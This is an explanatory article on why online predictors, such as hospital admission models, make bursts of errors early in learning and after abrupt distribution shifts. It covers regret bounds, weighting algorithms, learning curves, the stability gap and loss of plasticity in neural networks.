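# Error spikes in online prediction at the start of learning and after abrupt distribution shift

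## What does it mean for online predictions to be reliable?

In online prediction, a model predicts cases one after another and can learn from the true outcome of each case, which arrives later. Banks use it to predict which card payments are fraudulent, mail providers to predict which messages are spam, and hospitals to predict which patients will need a bed. In the more familiar form of machine learning, a model first learns from a fixed collection of past cases, and its builders then measure its accuracy on a second collection. In his 2026 foreword to Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019), Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi describes online learning as an interleaving of these two phases. The algorithm predicts each new case before learning from it.

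A two-phase test yields one accuracy figure before anyone relies on the model. A single figure can't describe an online predictor, because both the model and the kind of cases it handles may change between the first case and the thousandth. Predictions are especially risky at the start of a task and just after an abrupt change in the data, when a predictor can err far more often than usual over hundreds of cases even though its long-run average looks good.

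### The online protocol

Take a hospital emergency department in which a model predicts, when a nurse first assesses a patient, whether the hospital will admit that patient. Staff use the predictions to plan beds. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, built such a model on 133,814 visits to a hospital in Western Australia in 2016 and 2017, then tested it quarter by quarter on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. Used online, a model like this goes through the same four steps for every patient:

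1. A case arrives. The nurse enters the patient's age, complaint and vital signs, which are the inputs, x.
2. The model predicts the outcome: "admit" or "send home".
3. The true outcome, y, becomes known some hours later. Comparing it with the prediction gives a loss, a number that measures how bad the prediction was. For a yes-or-no prediction the simplest loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer.
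4. The model may update itself using the new pair of inputs and outcome, or it may stay as it is.

*A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) calls the last three steps predict, diagnose and update. *SafePredict* (Kocak, Ramirez and colleagues, 2017) uses nearly the same sequence and assumes only that each loss lies between 0 and 1. Its analysis also covers data that change without warning, because it assumes nothing about where the cases come from or how the model works.

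Real deployments depart from the protocol mostly at the third step. The feedback delay, the time between a prediction and its true outcome, is a few hours in the emergency department. In credit scoring it can be a year, as Gama and colleagues note, because the lender must wait to see who goes bankrupt, and many new applicants arrive in the meantime. Some outcomes never arrive. In the standard protocol, according to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), the learner sees the outcome whatever it predicted, but a spam filter may get user feedback only on messages that reached the inbox. A prediction can also change the outcome. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models*, warn that a hospital risk model may influence doctors' decisions and, through them, the data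 it later learns from.

### How the data can change

A distribution shift is a change in the process that generates the inputs, the outcomes or the relation between them. Write p(x) for how often each kind of input occurs, p(y) for how often each outcome occurs, and p(y | x) for the probability of an outcome given the inputs. There are three basic kinds of shift:

- A shift in the inputs, or covariate shift, changes p(x) and leaves p(y | x) alone. A nursing home opens near the hospital and more frail patients arrive, but a patient of a given age with a given complaint is as likely to need a bed as before.
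- A shift in outcome frequencies, or label shift, changes p(y) but not what each outcome looks like, p(x | y). *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) gives the example of an outbreak: more people have the disease, and the disease causes the same symptoms as ever.
- A shift in the relation, usually called concept drift, changes p(y | x). The hospital opens a same-day clinic for chest pain, and patients whom it would have admitted last month now go home. In an example from Gama and colleagues, a reader who has been following news about houses buys one and starts looking for a holiday home, so that the same articles now call for opposite answers.

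The listed kinds of shift can overlap. If 5% of arriving patients have influenza, and 80% of those patients cough compared with 10% of everyone else, then a coughing patient has about a 30% probability of having influenza. If an outbreak raises the share of patients with influenza to 20%, that probability rises to about 67%. This is a pure label shift, but it also changes the correct prediction for a coughing patient, and a model that learned the old frequencies will understate the risk by more than half.

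Researchers define "concept drift" differently. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) uses the term only for a change in p(y | x) while the inputs stay the same. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes. "Distribution shift" is the safer term when the kind of change is unknown, as it often is in practice.

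It is also hard to tell from an event alone whether it will shift the data. In a study of Toronto hospitals, *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, an upgrade to the blood test for heart damage at two hospitals caused no shift, but changes in the number of two other blood tests at another hospital did cause one. A shift may need no response if it leaves the correct predictions unchanged.

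Shifts differ in speed as well as in kind. Gama and colleagues give the example of a sensor in a chemical plant. If engineers replace it with one that has a different calibration, the readings change abruptly, and the moment of replacement is called a change point. If the sensor slowly wears out instead, the readings change in small steps and there is no single change point. In an intermediate pattern, which specialists call gradual in a narrower sense, old and new conditions alternate for a while until only the new ones remain.

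Slow changes in the data can make predictions less reliable. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that was trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010. On patients from 2017–2019, it missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms per 100 patients than expected from its earlier performance. Gradual change like this tends to raise the error rate over years, whereas an abrupt shift can raise it between one patient and the next.

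### Cumulative and rolling error rates

The cumulative error rate is the number of errors so far divided by the number of predictions so far. The rolling error rate is the share of errors among a fixed number of the most recent predictions, called the window. Both come from testing the model on each case before it learns from it. *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (Haug et al., 2022) describes this as the most common way to evaluate online models in practice.

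The cumulative and rolling error rates can differ greatly for the same predictor. For example, a predictor that makes 500 errors in 10,000 predictions has a cumulative error rate of 5%. Those errors may be spread evenly, about 50 in every 1,000 predictions, or 400 of them may fall in one stretch of 1,000, for an error rate of 40% there and about 1.1% over the remaining 9,000. The table compares a predictor whose errors are spread evenly with two whose errors are not, one with its bad stretch at the very start and one with it at the very end. The rolling rates use a window of 1,000 predictions.

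| After case | Even errors: both rates | Bad start: cumulative | Bad start: rolling | Bad end: cumulative | Bad end: rolling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 40% | 40% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 5,000 | 5% | 8.9% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 9,000 | 5% | 5.4% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 5% | 1.1% | 5% | 40% |

All three predictors finish with an average error of 5%. By then the one with the bad start has been working well for 9,000 cases, while the one with the bad end is wrong on 40% of cases. The Australian hospital received about 208 emergency visits a day, so a bad stretch of 1,000 cases there would last about five days and include 400 wrong predictions. Gama and colleagues criticize the use of averages in research for the same reason, because a method that does very well on the first half of the data and very badly on the second can score the same as one that is mediocre throughout.

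The main weakness of a rolling rate is that it depends on the choice of window. *Evaluating k-NN in the Classification of Data Streams with Concept Drift* (2022) uses 1,000 cases, the default in MOA, an open-source program for experiments on data streams. In the last pair of columns, the bad stretch is 100 cases old after case 9,100. A window of 1,000 still holds 900 cases from the good period, so the rolling rate is only 5%, whereas a window of 100 would give 40%. But short windows are noisy. If errors occur independently at a steady 5%, the rate over 100 cases has a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points, compared with 0.7 over 1,000.

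Feedback delay adds to the lag because nobody can score a prediction until its outcome arrives, as *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) points out. If a lender waits a year for each loan's outcome, today's rolling error rate reflects decisions made at least a year ago.

### Regret

Neither error rate reflects how hard the cases were. A 5% error rate is poor if a simple rule would have erred 1% of the time, but excellent if every rival model errs 20% of the time. Theorists therefore often use regret, which is the learner's total loss minus that of a chosen comparison predictor, the comparator, on the same cases. If regret grows more slowly than the number of cases, the average gap in loss per case shrinks towards zero.

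Orabona opens his book with a guessing game. In each round an opponent picks a number between 0 and 1, the learner guesses it, and the learner's loss is the squared difference. One simple strategy is to guess 0.5 in the first round and the average of all previous numbers in each later round. Orabona proves that after n rounds the strategy's regret, which is its total loss minus that of the best single guess in hindsight, is at most 4 + 4 ln n, whatever numbers the opponent picks. For 10,000 rounds the bound is about 41, or 0.004 per round.

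This guarantee is strong, but it allows a very long failure. Suppose the opponent picks 0 for the first 5,000 rounds and 1 for the next 5,000. The best single guess is 0.5, with a total loss of 2,500. The averaging strategy loses almost nothing in the first half. After the change, its guess climbs slowly from 0 and is still just short of 0.5 in the final round, so it is closer to the old number than to the new one throughout the second half. Its total loss is still only about 2,501, which gives a regret of less than 1. Against a comparator that can switch from 0 to 1 at the change point, the same guesses have a regret of about 2,501.

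A regret figure therefore means little without its comparator. Feng and colleagues use two for their hospital risk models: the original model, never updated, and the best sequence of updates chosen in hindsight. Their guarantees hold for any data, but only for the average loss over the whole period. The researchers caution that an updated model may do worse than the original at some points.

For the staff of an emergency department, the more useful requirement is probably a ceiling on the rolling error rate, such as no more than 10% wrong over any 500 consecutive patients. The right level and window depend on the consequences of an error. Setting them defines what counts as a failure. An error spike is a temporary period in which the error rate is well above its usual or required level. A run of bad predictions is a stretch of consecutive cases over which the rate stays above the required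 level, though some individual predictions may be right.

### Two causes of error spikes

Kocak and colleagues present SafePredict, an algorithm that withholds some of a model's answers to limit errors among the rest. They describe two situations that might produce "long sequences of bad predictions" from the underlying model, which they call the base predictor. The first is the beginning of a task, when they say most predictors have a high error rate, which falls as they see more examples and learn from their mistakes. The second is an abrupt change in the data, which they say degrades the base predictor significantly until it has learned the new distribution.

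They offer this as motivation for their algorithm and do not measure how common each cause is. But simulations by Feng and colleagues show something like the first cause. When 500 simulated patients arrived one at a time, the mismatch between predicted risks and actual outcomes spiked early, then quickly disappeared as data accumulated.

The same study suggests a third cause of error spikes, the update in the fourth step of the protocol. In another simulation, the researchers switched the underlying model from relearning on the latest 75 patients to relearning on the latest 30. The model suddenly got worse, and so did every updating method that drew on it, though these methods then recovered, some faster than others. This happened even when the patient data followed a single stable distribution throughout the run.

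The start of a task and an abrupt shift are still the cases to understand first, because every deployment has a start and few can rule out a shift. At the start, the predictor has too few examples of any kind. Just after a change point, it has few examples from the new process and perhaps many thousands from the old one, which may now lead it to wrong predictions. This difference affects the recovery time, which is the number of steps from a change point until the excess error stays acceptably low.

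## Why do predictors make more errors at the start of a task?

A new predictor makes errors because many rules still fit the few cases it has seen. Suppose an emergency department sorts patients by ten kinds of complaint, and for each kind admits either every patient or none. That allows 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible admission rules. If every rule is equally likely, earlier patients provide no clue to the right answer when a complaint comes up for the first time, so any predictor will get an average of five of the ten first cases wrong. *Look buddy, it's transient, shifting like water* (Aberlé, Quinn and Saday, 2026) uses the same argument to prove a minimum number of errors for every possible learner.

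How soon the errors come depends on how common each complaint is. If the ten complaints are equally common, it takes about 29 patients on average for all of them to appear. If one complaint affects only one patient in a thousand, the predictor may not make its last error until it has seen about a thousand patients.

### When one rule is perfect

The halving algorithm gives the simplest guarantee about early errors. Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, traces the idea to several earlier authors. The algorithm starts with a finite list of candidate rules, one of which is never wrong. For each case, it predicts what most of the remaining rules predict. After it sees the outcome, it removes every rule that got the case wrong.

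If the majority was wrong, at least half of the remaining rules were wrong, so each mistake at least halves the list. A list of 1,000 rules shrinks to at most 500 after one mistake, 250 after two, and 1 after nine. That last rule must be the perfect one, so the algorithm never makes a tenth mistake. With N rules, the algorithm makes at most log₂ N mistakes, and doubling the list raises this limit by only one.

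This result depends on the majority vote. Shalev-Shwartz (2012) shows in *Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization* that a learner that follows any rule not yet refuted can make N − 1 mistakes, or 999 here. This can happen if each rule admits only one of 1,000 kinds of patient. The learner may follow one rule after another and wrongly admit a patient each time, whereas a majority of the rules would nearly always send the patient home. Littlestone notes that the halving algorithm makes at most one mistake with a list of rules like this.

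The bound limits the number of mistakes but not their timing. Littlestone points out that the same case could recur many times at the start, followed much later by cases that the learner can't yet handle. The nine mistakes might fall on the first nine patients, or the ninth might come after 50,000. The bound still gives a department a ceiling on its rolling error rate, since at most nine mistakes in any 500 consecutive patients is at most 1.8%. The halving algorithm can make a long run of bad predictions only if the list of rules is vastly longer or has no perfect rule on it.

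The worst case can also be far from the typical one. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, study rules such as an alarm that sounds when a reading falls inside a certain band. On a scale of 4,095 points there are about 8.4 million possible bands, and the best guarantee any non-random learner can offer is at most 22 mistakes. When the bands and the order of the points were random, the learner with this guarantee made 10.96 mistakes on average. A simpler learner, which predicts "no alarm" until the first alarm and then narrows down the two ends of the band, averaged 8.04, about three fewer, although it can make 23 in the worst case.

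### When no rule is perfect

In practice, a list of rules rarely includes a perfect one. Without one, the halving algorithm may eventually eliminate every rule and have none left to predict with.

Shalev-Shwartz describes a more basic obstacle, which he attributes to Cover. Suppose the only rules are "always admit" and "never admit", and an opponent waits for each prediction and then declares the opposite outcome. The learner is wrong every time, while one of the two rules is right at least half the time, so the regret is at least half the number of cases. The learner can overcome this obstacle by making its predictions partly random, provided the opponent must fix each outcome before the learner's random choice.

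The exponentially weighted average forecaster works this way. Kocak and colleagues, who build SafePredict on it, describe the following steps:

1. Give each of the N rules a weight. With no reason to prefer one rule, each starts at 1/N.
2. For each case, pick a rule at random, with probability equal to its weight, and use its prediction.
3. When the outcome arrives, multiply each rule's weight by e^(−η × loss), where the loss is that rule's own loss on the case and η is a positive number, the learning rate. Then divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to 1.

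If η is 0.74, an error cuts a rule's weight roughly in half relative to a rule that was right. A rule's weight never reaches zero, so a rule that does badly at first can recover.

For any sequence of T outcomes, the forecaster's expected regret against the best of N rules is at most (ln N)/η + ηT/8, where η is the learning rate. As η increases, the first term shrinks because the forecaster finds a good rule faster, but the second grows because it overreacts more to individual cases. The bound is smallest at η = √(8 ln N / T), where it equals √((T ln N)/2).

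With 1,000 rules, this guarantee allows about 19 excess errors in the first 100 cases (19%) and about 186 in the first 10,000 (1.9%). If the best rule errs on 10% of the first 100 patients, the forecaster could err on 29% and still meet the guarantee.

The two percentages come from different learning rates, 0.74 for 100 cases and 0.074 for 10,000. A forecaster with the lower rate has almost no guarantee for its first 100 cases. If the learning rate shrinks as cases arrive, the number of cases doesn't have to be chosen in advance. *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, a standard textbook, gives a bound for this kind of forecaster. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (2010) improves the bound to √(T ln N). The table shows the permitted average excess error for 1,000 rules.

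| Cases so far | Rate set for exactly this many cases | Rate set for 10,000 cases | Shrinking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19% | 94% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 5.9% | 10% | 8.3% |
| 10,000 | 1.9% | 1.9% | 2.6% |

These percentages are worst-case limits. Kocak and colleagues note a matching lower bound, so some sequences of outcomes are this hard, but ordinary data can be much easier. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) analyzes the same forecaster, under the name Hedge, for random losses when one rule is clearly better on average than the rest. Its regret stays below a constant multiple of (ln N) divided by the gap between the best rule and the next best, however many cases follow. For 1,000 rules and a gap of ten percentage points, (ln N)/gap is about 69. The learning rate in this result follows the same shrinking schedule as in the last column of the table,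 which can be used without knowing in advance whether the data will be easy.

### How error falls with experience

The simplest predictor is an average. When cases are independent draws from a fixed process, the average's expected squared error as an estimate of the process's mean is the variance of one case divided by the number of cases, so error is largest at the start. For example, if 30% of a hospital's patients need a bed, the variance of that yes-or-no outcome is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the hospital's estimate of the share is typically off by about 14 percentage points after 10 patients, 4.6 after 100 and 1.4 after 1,000.

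The benefit of each new patient falls quickly. If the hospital predicts the average so far for each new patient, more than half of the excess squared error over 10,000 patients comes from the first 100. A more detailed model learns more slowly. If it makes separate estimates for 50 equally common complaints, each estimate rests on only 20 patients after the first 1,000 and is still typically off by 10 points. The shortage of examples also affects a new predictor's error margins.

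A learning curve shows how the error rate falls as the number of examples, n, grows. Aberlé and colleagues work out an exact case in which the right rule is to admit everyone with a temperature above some cut-off. The cut-off is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, and patients' temperatures are spread evenly over it. After n patients, the cut-off lies in a gap between two known temperatures. The next patient's temperature falls in the same gap with probability 2/(n + 2), and the best possible guess is then wrong a quarter of the time. The error rate is therefore 1/(2(n + 2)), or 25% for the first patient, 5% after 8 patients and 0.5% after 98. Over 10,000 patients, the expected number of errors is about 4.4, nearly half of them in the first 100.

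An opponent who chose the temperatures could force an error on every case by always picking a point inside the remaining gap and declaring the prediction wrong. Early errors therefore depend on how the cases arrive as well as on the candidate rules.

Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) prove in *A Theory of Universal Learning* that the best achievable error can fall in only three ways as the number of training examples, n, grows: exponentially, in proportion to 1/n, or arbitrarily slowly. The result assumes that the data source is fixed and that the candidate rules include a perfect one, or ones as close to perfect as one likes.

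For any finite list of rules, the chance that an imperfect rule still fits every example falls exponentially with the number of examples. If every imperfect rule errs on at least 5% of cases, a given one gets through n examples without an error with probability at most 0.95ⁿ, so the chance that any of 1,000 does is at most 1,000 × 0.95ⁿ. This bound is 3.5% after 200 examples and 0.02% after 300. Although it falls exponentially, it stays above 100% for the first 134 examples and is therefore useless there.

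The temperature rule has a 1/n curve. If the thermometer shows only whole degrees, the curve becomes exponential, because the examples eventually determine the cut-off exactly. Curves are slowest when the candidates include every possible rule. A learner can still approach zero error on any data source, but no rate is guaranteed. For any rate, however slow, there is a data source on which the learner's error is repeatedly higher than that rate allows.

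These cases differ in how long an opponent could keep asking questions whose answers remain open. A Littlestone tree is a branching plan of such questions, in which each question depends on the earlier answers and every possible series of answers fits some candidate rule. A VCL tree has one question at the first step, two together at the second, three at the third and so on. Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, show that the same trees also determine the curves when no rule is perfect and error is measured as the excess over the best rule.

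| Candidate rules | Error with a perfect rule | Excess error without one |
|---|---|---|
| Finite list | Exponential | Exponential |
| Infinite, but no infinite Littlestone tree | Exponential | Almost exponential |
| Infinite Littlestone tree, but no infinite VCL tree | 1/n | Faster than 1/√n |
| Infinite VCL tree | Arbitrarily slow | Arbitrarily slow |

The most common method, choosing the rule with the fewest errors on past examples, does not always reach these rates. Hanneke and Xu (2025), in *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*, find that when no rule is perfect, the method's excess error can fall exponentially, faster than 1/√n, or arbitrarily slowly, but there is no almost exponential category. For rules in the second row of the table, this method is therefore slower than the best one.

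All these rates leave out constants that depend on the data source, and those constants largely determine how long the early period lasts. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, offers a simple model of where they come from. A learner masters each situation the first time it meets it, so errors come from new ones. With 100 equally common situations, the chance that the next case presents a new situation falls exponentially, to 37% after 100 cases and 0.7% after 500.

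Now suppose that half of all cases come from 10 common situations and the other half from 1,000 rare ones. In the same model, the chance that the next case is a new situation is 48% after 100 cases, 39% after 500 and still 4% after 5,000. When the frequencies of situations follow a power law, with a long tail of rare ones, the learning curve does too. Novikov concludes that the shape of a learning curve mostly reflects the environment and not the learner, which is probably too strong for modern predictors because, as Novikov acknowledges, the model leaves out generalization from one situation to another. The model does explain why a predictor can become accurate on common cases within days but stay inaccurate on rare ones for months.

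### Good and bad head starts

Most predictors can start with some prior knowledge. A hospital may already know which admission rules are plausible, or it may start from another hospital's model (transfer) or its own model from last year (a warm start). The most ambitious approach is pretraining, in which a model first learns from a large body of other data.

The forecaster above can give some rules a head start through unequal initial weights. If the best rule starts with weight w, the limit on excess error includes the term ln(1/w)/η instead of (ln N)/η. With η at 0.74, a starting weight of one half lowers the limit over the first 100 cases from 19% to 10%, while a weight of one in a million raises it to 28%. Misplaced confidence therefore raises the limit surprisingly little, as long as every rule keeps some weight. A rule that starts at zero stays there because each update multiplies its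 current weight. A variant called fixed share gives every rule a small minimum weight after each case, which also helps when the best rule changes.

For estimates, the strength of a head start matters as much as its accuracy. Suppose again that 30% of patients need a bed, and the hospital starts from another hospital's figure, which it treats as if it came from 50 of its own patients. The table gives the typical error of the estimate, in percentage points, with no head start and with two borrowed figures.

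| Own patients so far | No head start | Borrowed figure of 32% | Borrowed figure of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.5 | 2.6 | 18.3 |
| 20 | 10.2 | 3.3 | 14.6 |
| 200 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| 2,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The 32% figure helps a great deal for the first few dozen patients and makes almost no difference after 2,000. Even the 50% figure is better than nothing for the first six patients, because an average of so few is unreliable, but from the seventh patient on it makes the estimate worse. The harm lasts longer if the hospital gives more weight to the borrowed figure. If the 50% figure counted as 10,000 patients instead of 50, the estimate would still be about 17 points too high after 2,000 patients.

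Pretraining can help in a similar way, by making some rules much more plausible than others before the first case arrives. For example, cutting a list of a million candidate rules to 1,000 would lower the halving algorithm's limit from 19 mistakes to 9. If the cut removed the perfect rule, the limit would no longer hold. A real pretrained model doesn't keep an explicit list, but it also starts well if the new task resembles what it has learned, and badly if familiar-looking inputs now call for different answers.

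Much pretraining data consists of inputs without outcomes, and it isn't obvious that these should help. *Optimal Mistake Bounds for Transductive Online Learning* (Chase, Hanneke and colleagues, 2025) settled a 30-year-old question about an extreme case, in which the learner sees every future input in advance but none of the outcomes. Without this preview, the lowest limit on mistakes that a learner can guarantee is the Littlestone dimension d, which is the depth of the deepest Littlestone tree. With the preview, the limit can fall to the order of √d for some sets of rules, but never lower. A limit of 100 mistakes might become one of about 10, up to a constant factor.

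The temperature rule shows why a preview helps. If the hospital knew the temperatures of its next 10,000 patients, a cut-off could divide them in at most 10,001 ways, and the halving algorithm would make at most 13 mistakes. Without the preview, an opponent could force 10,000 mistakes.

Hospitals don't get such lists, but they may have decent forecasts. Raman and Tewari (2024), in *Online Classification with Predictions*, design a learner that uses forecasts of future inputs. It makes fewer mistakes when the forecasts are better, and it still matches the usual worst-case guarantee when they are useless. This property would be useful in any head start, but the borrowed figure of 50% lacks it.

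Knowing the inputs in advance helps much less when cases are drawn at random from a fixed source. Chase and colleagues note that learners in that setting need a similar number of examples with or without this knowledge. This suggests that when a pretrained model starts well on ordinary data, it does so mainly because its old tasks resemble the new one, not because it is familiar with the inputs. A hospital can test for that resemblance before relying on the model by running the pretrained model and an untrained copy on the same past patients, in order of arrival, and comparing their errors over the first few hundred.

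## Why does the error rate jump when the data change abruptly?

The error rate jumps because the predictor is still using a rule it learned from the old data. After its early errors, that rule fits most of the cases it has seen, but an abrupt shift brings cases that the rule may not fit. Suppose the emergency department's model errs on 10% of every kind of patient, and a new policy then reverses the right answer for 15% of patients. The model now errs on 90% of those patients, since it is right only where it used to be wrong. Its overall error rate immediately rises from 10% to 22%. If the mix of inputs stays the same, the jump can't be larger than the share of cases whose right answer has changed.

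### What each kind of shift does to accuracy

A shift in the inputs can raise the error rate by giving the model more of the cases it handles badly, even though the correct answer for each case stays the same. Suppose a model errs on 5% of patients under 80 and 20% of older ones. If a new nursing home raises the share of older patients from 10% to 40%, the error rate rises from 6.5% to 11%, although the model is no worse for any individual patient. If the extra patients were under 80, the error rate would fall.

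The error rate can rise much more when the new inputs are unlike anything in the training data. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) trained image classifiers to recognize broad categories from some subtypes, such as certain kinds of dog, and tested them on other subtypes of the same categories, so the correct label for a new kind of dog was still "dog". Accuracy fell by 29 to 40 percentage points on most of their image collections, but by only 7 to 13 points on a collection of species photographs, where the models had learned each category from an average of 137 species.

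The effect also depends on the model. If new thermometers read half a degree too high, a model that admits everyone above a cut-off temperature will admit too many people, but a model that ignores temperature will be unaffected. *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift* (Landers, 2026) shows mathematically that, for a model that has stopped learning, how fast a prediction changes depends on how fast the inputs move and how sensitive the model is in that direction. The proof assumes continuous movement, so it doesn't cover a sudden jump, but it explains why the size of a shift alone is a poor guide to its harm.

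A shift in outcome frequencies can make the old rule wrong, make the task harder, or both. In the earlier influenza example, 80% of patients with influenza cough, compared with 10% of everyone else. The table gives the error rates of two simple rules for predicting who has influenza.

| Share of patients with influenza | Predict influenza for nobody | Predict it for everyone who coughs |
|---|---|---|
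| 5% | 5% | 10.5% |
| 20% | 20% | 12% |

When 5% of patients have influenza, the best rule is to predict influenza for nobody, which gives a 5% error rate. If an outbreak raises the share of patients with influenza to 20%, that rule's error rate also rises to 20%. Relearning can reduce it only to 12%, so 8 of the 15 added percentage points are excess error and the other 7 are unavoidable. If the outbreak keeps the share below about one patient in nine, there is nothing to relearn because predicting influenza for nobody is still the best rule.

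When the outbreak ends, the error rate of a model that has learned the coughing rule falls slightly, from 12% to 10.5%, even though the other rule would now be wrong only 5% of the time. An out-of-date rule can therefore go unnoticed because the error rate is improving.

### Why old evidence slows recovery

Suppose a running average covers 1,000 observations with mean 0, and the mean jumps to 1. After 100 new observations, the average has moved only to 100/1,100, or about 0.09, so it is still wrong by 0.91. After 1,000 new observations it is wrong by 0.5, and it needs 9,000 to come within 0.1 of the new mean.

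An estimator that restarts at the change point averages only the new observations. If the noise variance is 1, its expected squared error after 100 new observations is 1/100, or 0.01, compared with 0.83 for the full average. The table gives typical errors, which are the square roots of the expected squared errors.

| New observations | Average of all observations | Average since the change |
|---|---|---|
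| 10 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

After an abrupt change, a predictor that averages all past observations needs as many new observations as it has old ones to halve its error, so it recovers more slowly when it has a long record of accurate predictions.

Restarting can also increase the error. If the mean had jumped by only 0.1, the full average would have been more accurate than the restarted one for about the first 110 new observations, because the restarted average would have had too little data. A later section covers rules for restarting, which have to account for this risk without using the size of the jump, since it is unknown.

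Forecasters that weight rules by their past losses have a similar problem. Suppose rule A errs on 10% of the first 1,000 cases and rule B on 60%, and then a shift swaps their error rates. B is 500 errors behind at the shift and makes up one error every two cases, so it needs 1,000 cases to catch up. For most of those cases, the forecaster follows A and is wrong 60% of the time. The fixed-share variant avoids most of this delay. If B's weight never falls below 0.001 and the learning rate is 0.074, B catches up in about 190 cases.

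### The stability gap in neural networks

A neural network computes its predictions from a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Each update moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss on the latest cases. The network doesn't keep counts of old observations that new ones would have to outnumber, so it can sometimes adapt quickly. But the same weights produce the predictions for every kind of case, so an update that corrects the predictions for chest-pain patients may make those for other patients worse.

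Networks forget old tasks while learning new ones. A common remedy is replay, which mixes stored old cases into the training data. Studies of such remedies usually measured accuracy only after training on each new task. In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) measured it after every update. They found that accuracy on old tasks dropped sharply when a new task began and then partly recovered. They called this the stability gap.

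In one experiment, a network with 1,000 stored images for replay learned to read handwritten digits at three successive angles. The lowest accuracy on earlier angles averaged 94.3% when the angle changed by 10° each time and 69.2% when it changed by 80°. The usual measure, average accuracy at the end of training, differed by only 6.6 points between these two conditions, so it did not reflect most of the drop.

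De Lange and colleagues attribute the drop and the recovery to the size of the errors. When the new task begins, the network already fits the stored old cases, so they have almost no influence on the next update, while the new cases produce large errors and dominate it. After a few such updates, the network predicts the old cases less accurately, so their influence grows again and the network relearns them.

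*Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) reports a gap even when the network trains on all the old and new data together, so storing more data does not necessarily remove it. Accuracy can also drop without a shift. *Chunking* (2023) divides unchanging image collections into ten parts and trains a network on one part after another. On two of the three collections, accuracy drops suddenly at the start of most parts. Similarly, Feng and colleagues caused an error spike just by changing the training window.

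More recent work has found the gap outside image classification. *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024) notes reports of it in the continued training of large language models. Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, looked for it in systems that learn by trial and error from rewards. They trained four algorithms to balance a pole using three encodings of the same sensor readings. They introduced the encodings one after another, and the algorithms kept practising on all earlier ones. Over 50 runs each, all four did sharply worse on an earlier encoding after at least one change, then recovered partly or fully.

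The researchers also moved the weights in a straight line from their values before a change to their values after it. For two of the four algorithms, average performance stayed high along the whole line, so the weights could have changed without the drop, but ordinary training followed a different path. *STABLE* (2026) describes a training method that pulls the weights back when they move too far from their earlier values, and reports that networks forget less with this method.

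For a deployed predictor, the gap matters most when a shift affects only some cases or when old conditions return. If the right answer changes for 15% of patients, a network that relearns may also make more errors on the other 85% for a while. The size of that increase is hard to estimate because these experiments switch between artificial tasks, which differ more clearly than a hospital's patients do from one month to the next.

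### Loss of plasticity

Relearning usually continues from the old weights, which can help at first but may hinder learning after many changes. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) taught a network to recognize 5 classes of image, then 10, and so on up to 100, while keeping all the earlier classes in training. At each stage they compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same classes. Continuing from the old weights gave better accuracy at first. After 40 classes this advantage had disappeared, and with all 100 the older network was 5% less accurate than the one trained from scratch.

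The researchers call this decline in the ability to learn a loss of plasticity. Unlike forgetting, it makes the network do badly on new material. They also gave networks a long series of equally difficult tasks, each of which involved telling two kinds of object apart. Networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse. In a third experiment, a simulated ant-like robot had to relearn how to walk every 2 million steps, when the floor's friction changed abruptly. A standard algorithm did well until the first change, then did worse and worse.

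Abruptness seems to be part of the cause. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, trained a network to memorize random labels for images of digits, and replaced all the labels for each new task. After 50 tasks, the network's accuracy on its training images had fallen from 100% to chance. When they spread each replacement over 50 small steps, accuracy stayed nearly perfect.

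Loss of plasticity also affects language models, though more mildly. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models with between 5 million and 314 million weights on eight languages in rotation. They regularly tested how efficiently a copy of each model could learn Vietnamese, which wasn't in the rotation. Every model eventually learned it more slowly, but this happened later in larger models. Their fitted trend predicts that a model ten times as large can train about 6.7 times as long before its learning efficiency measurably declines. For a model with a billion weights, the predicted decline comes after 1.8 trillion tokens (short pieces of text).

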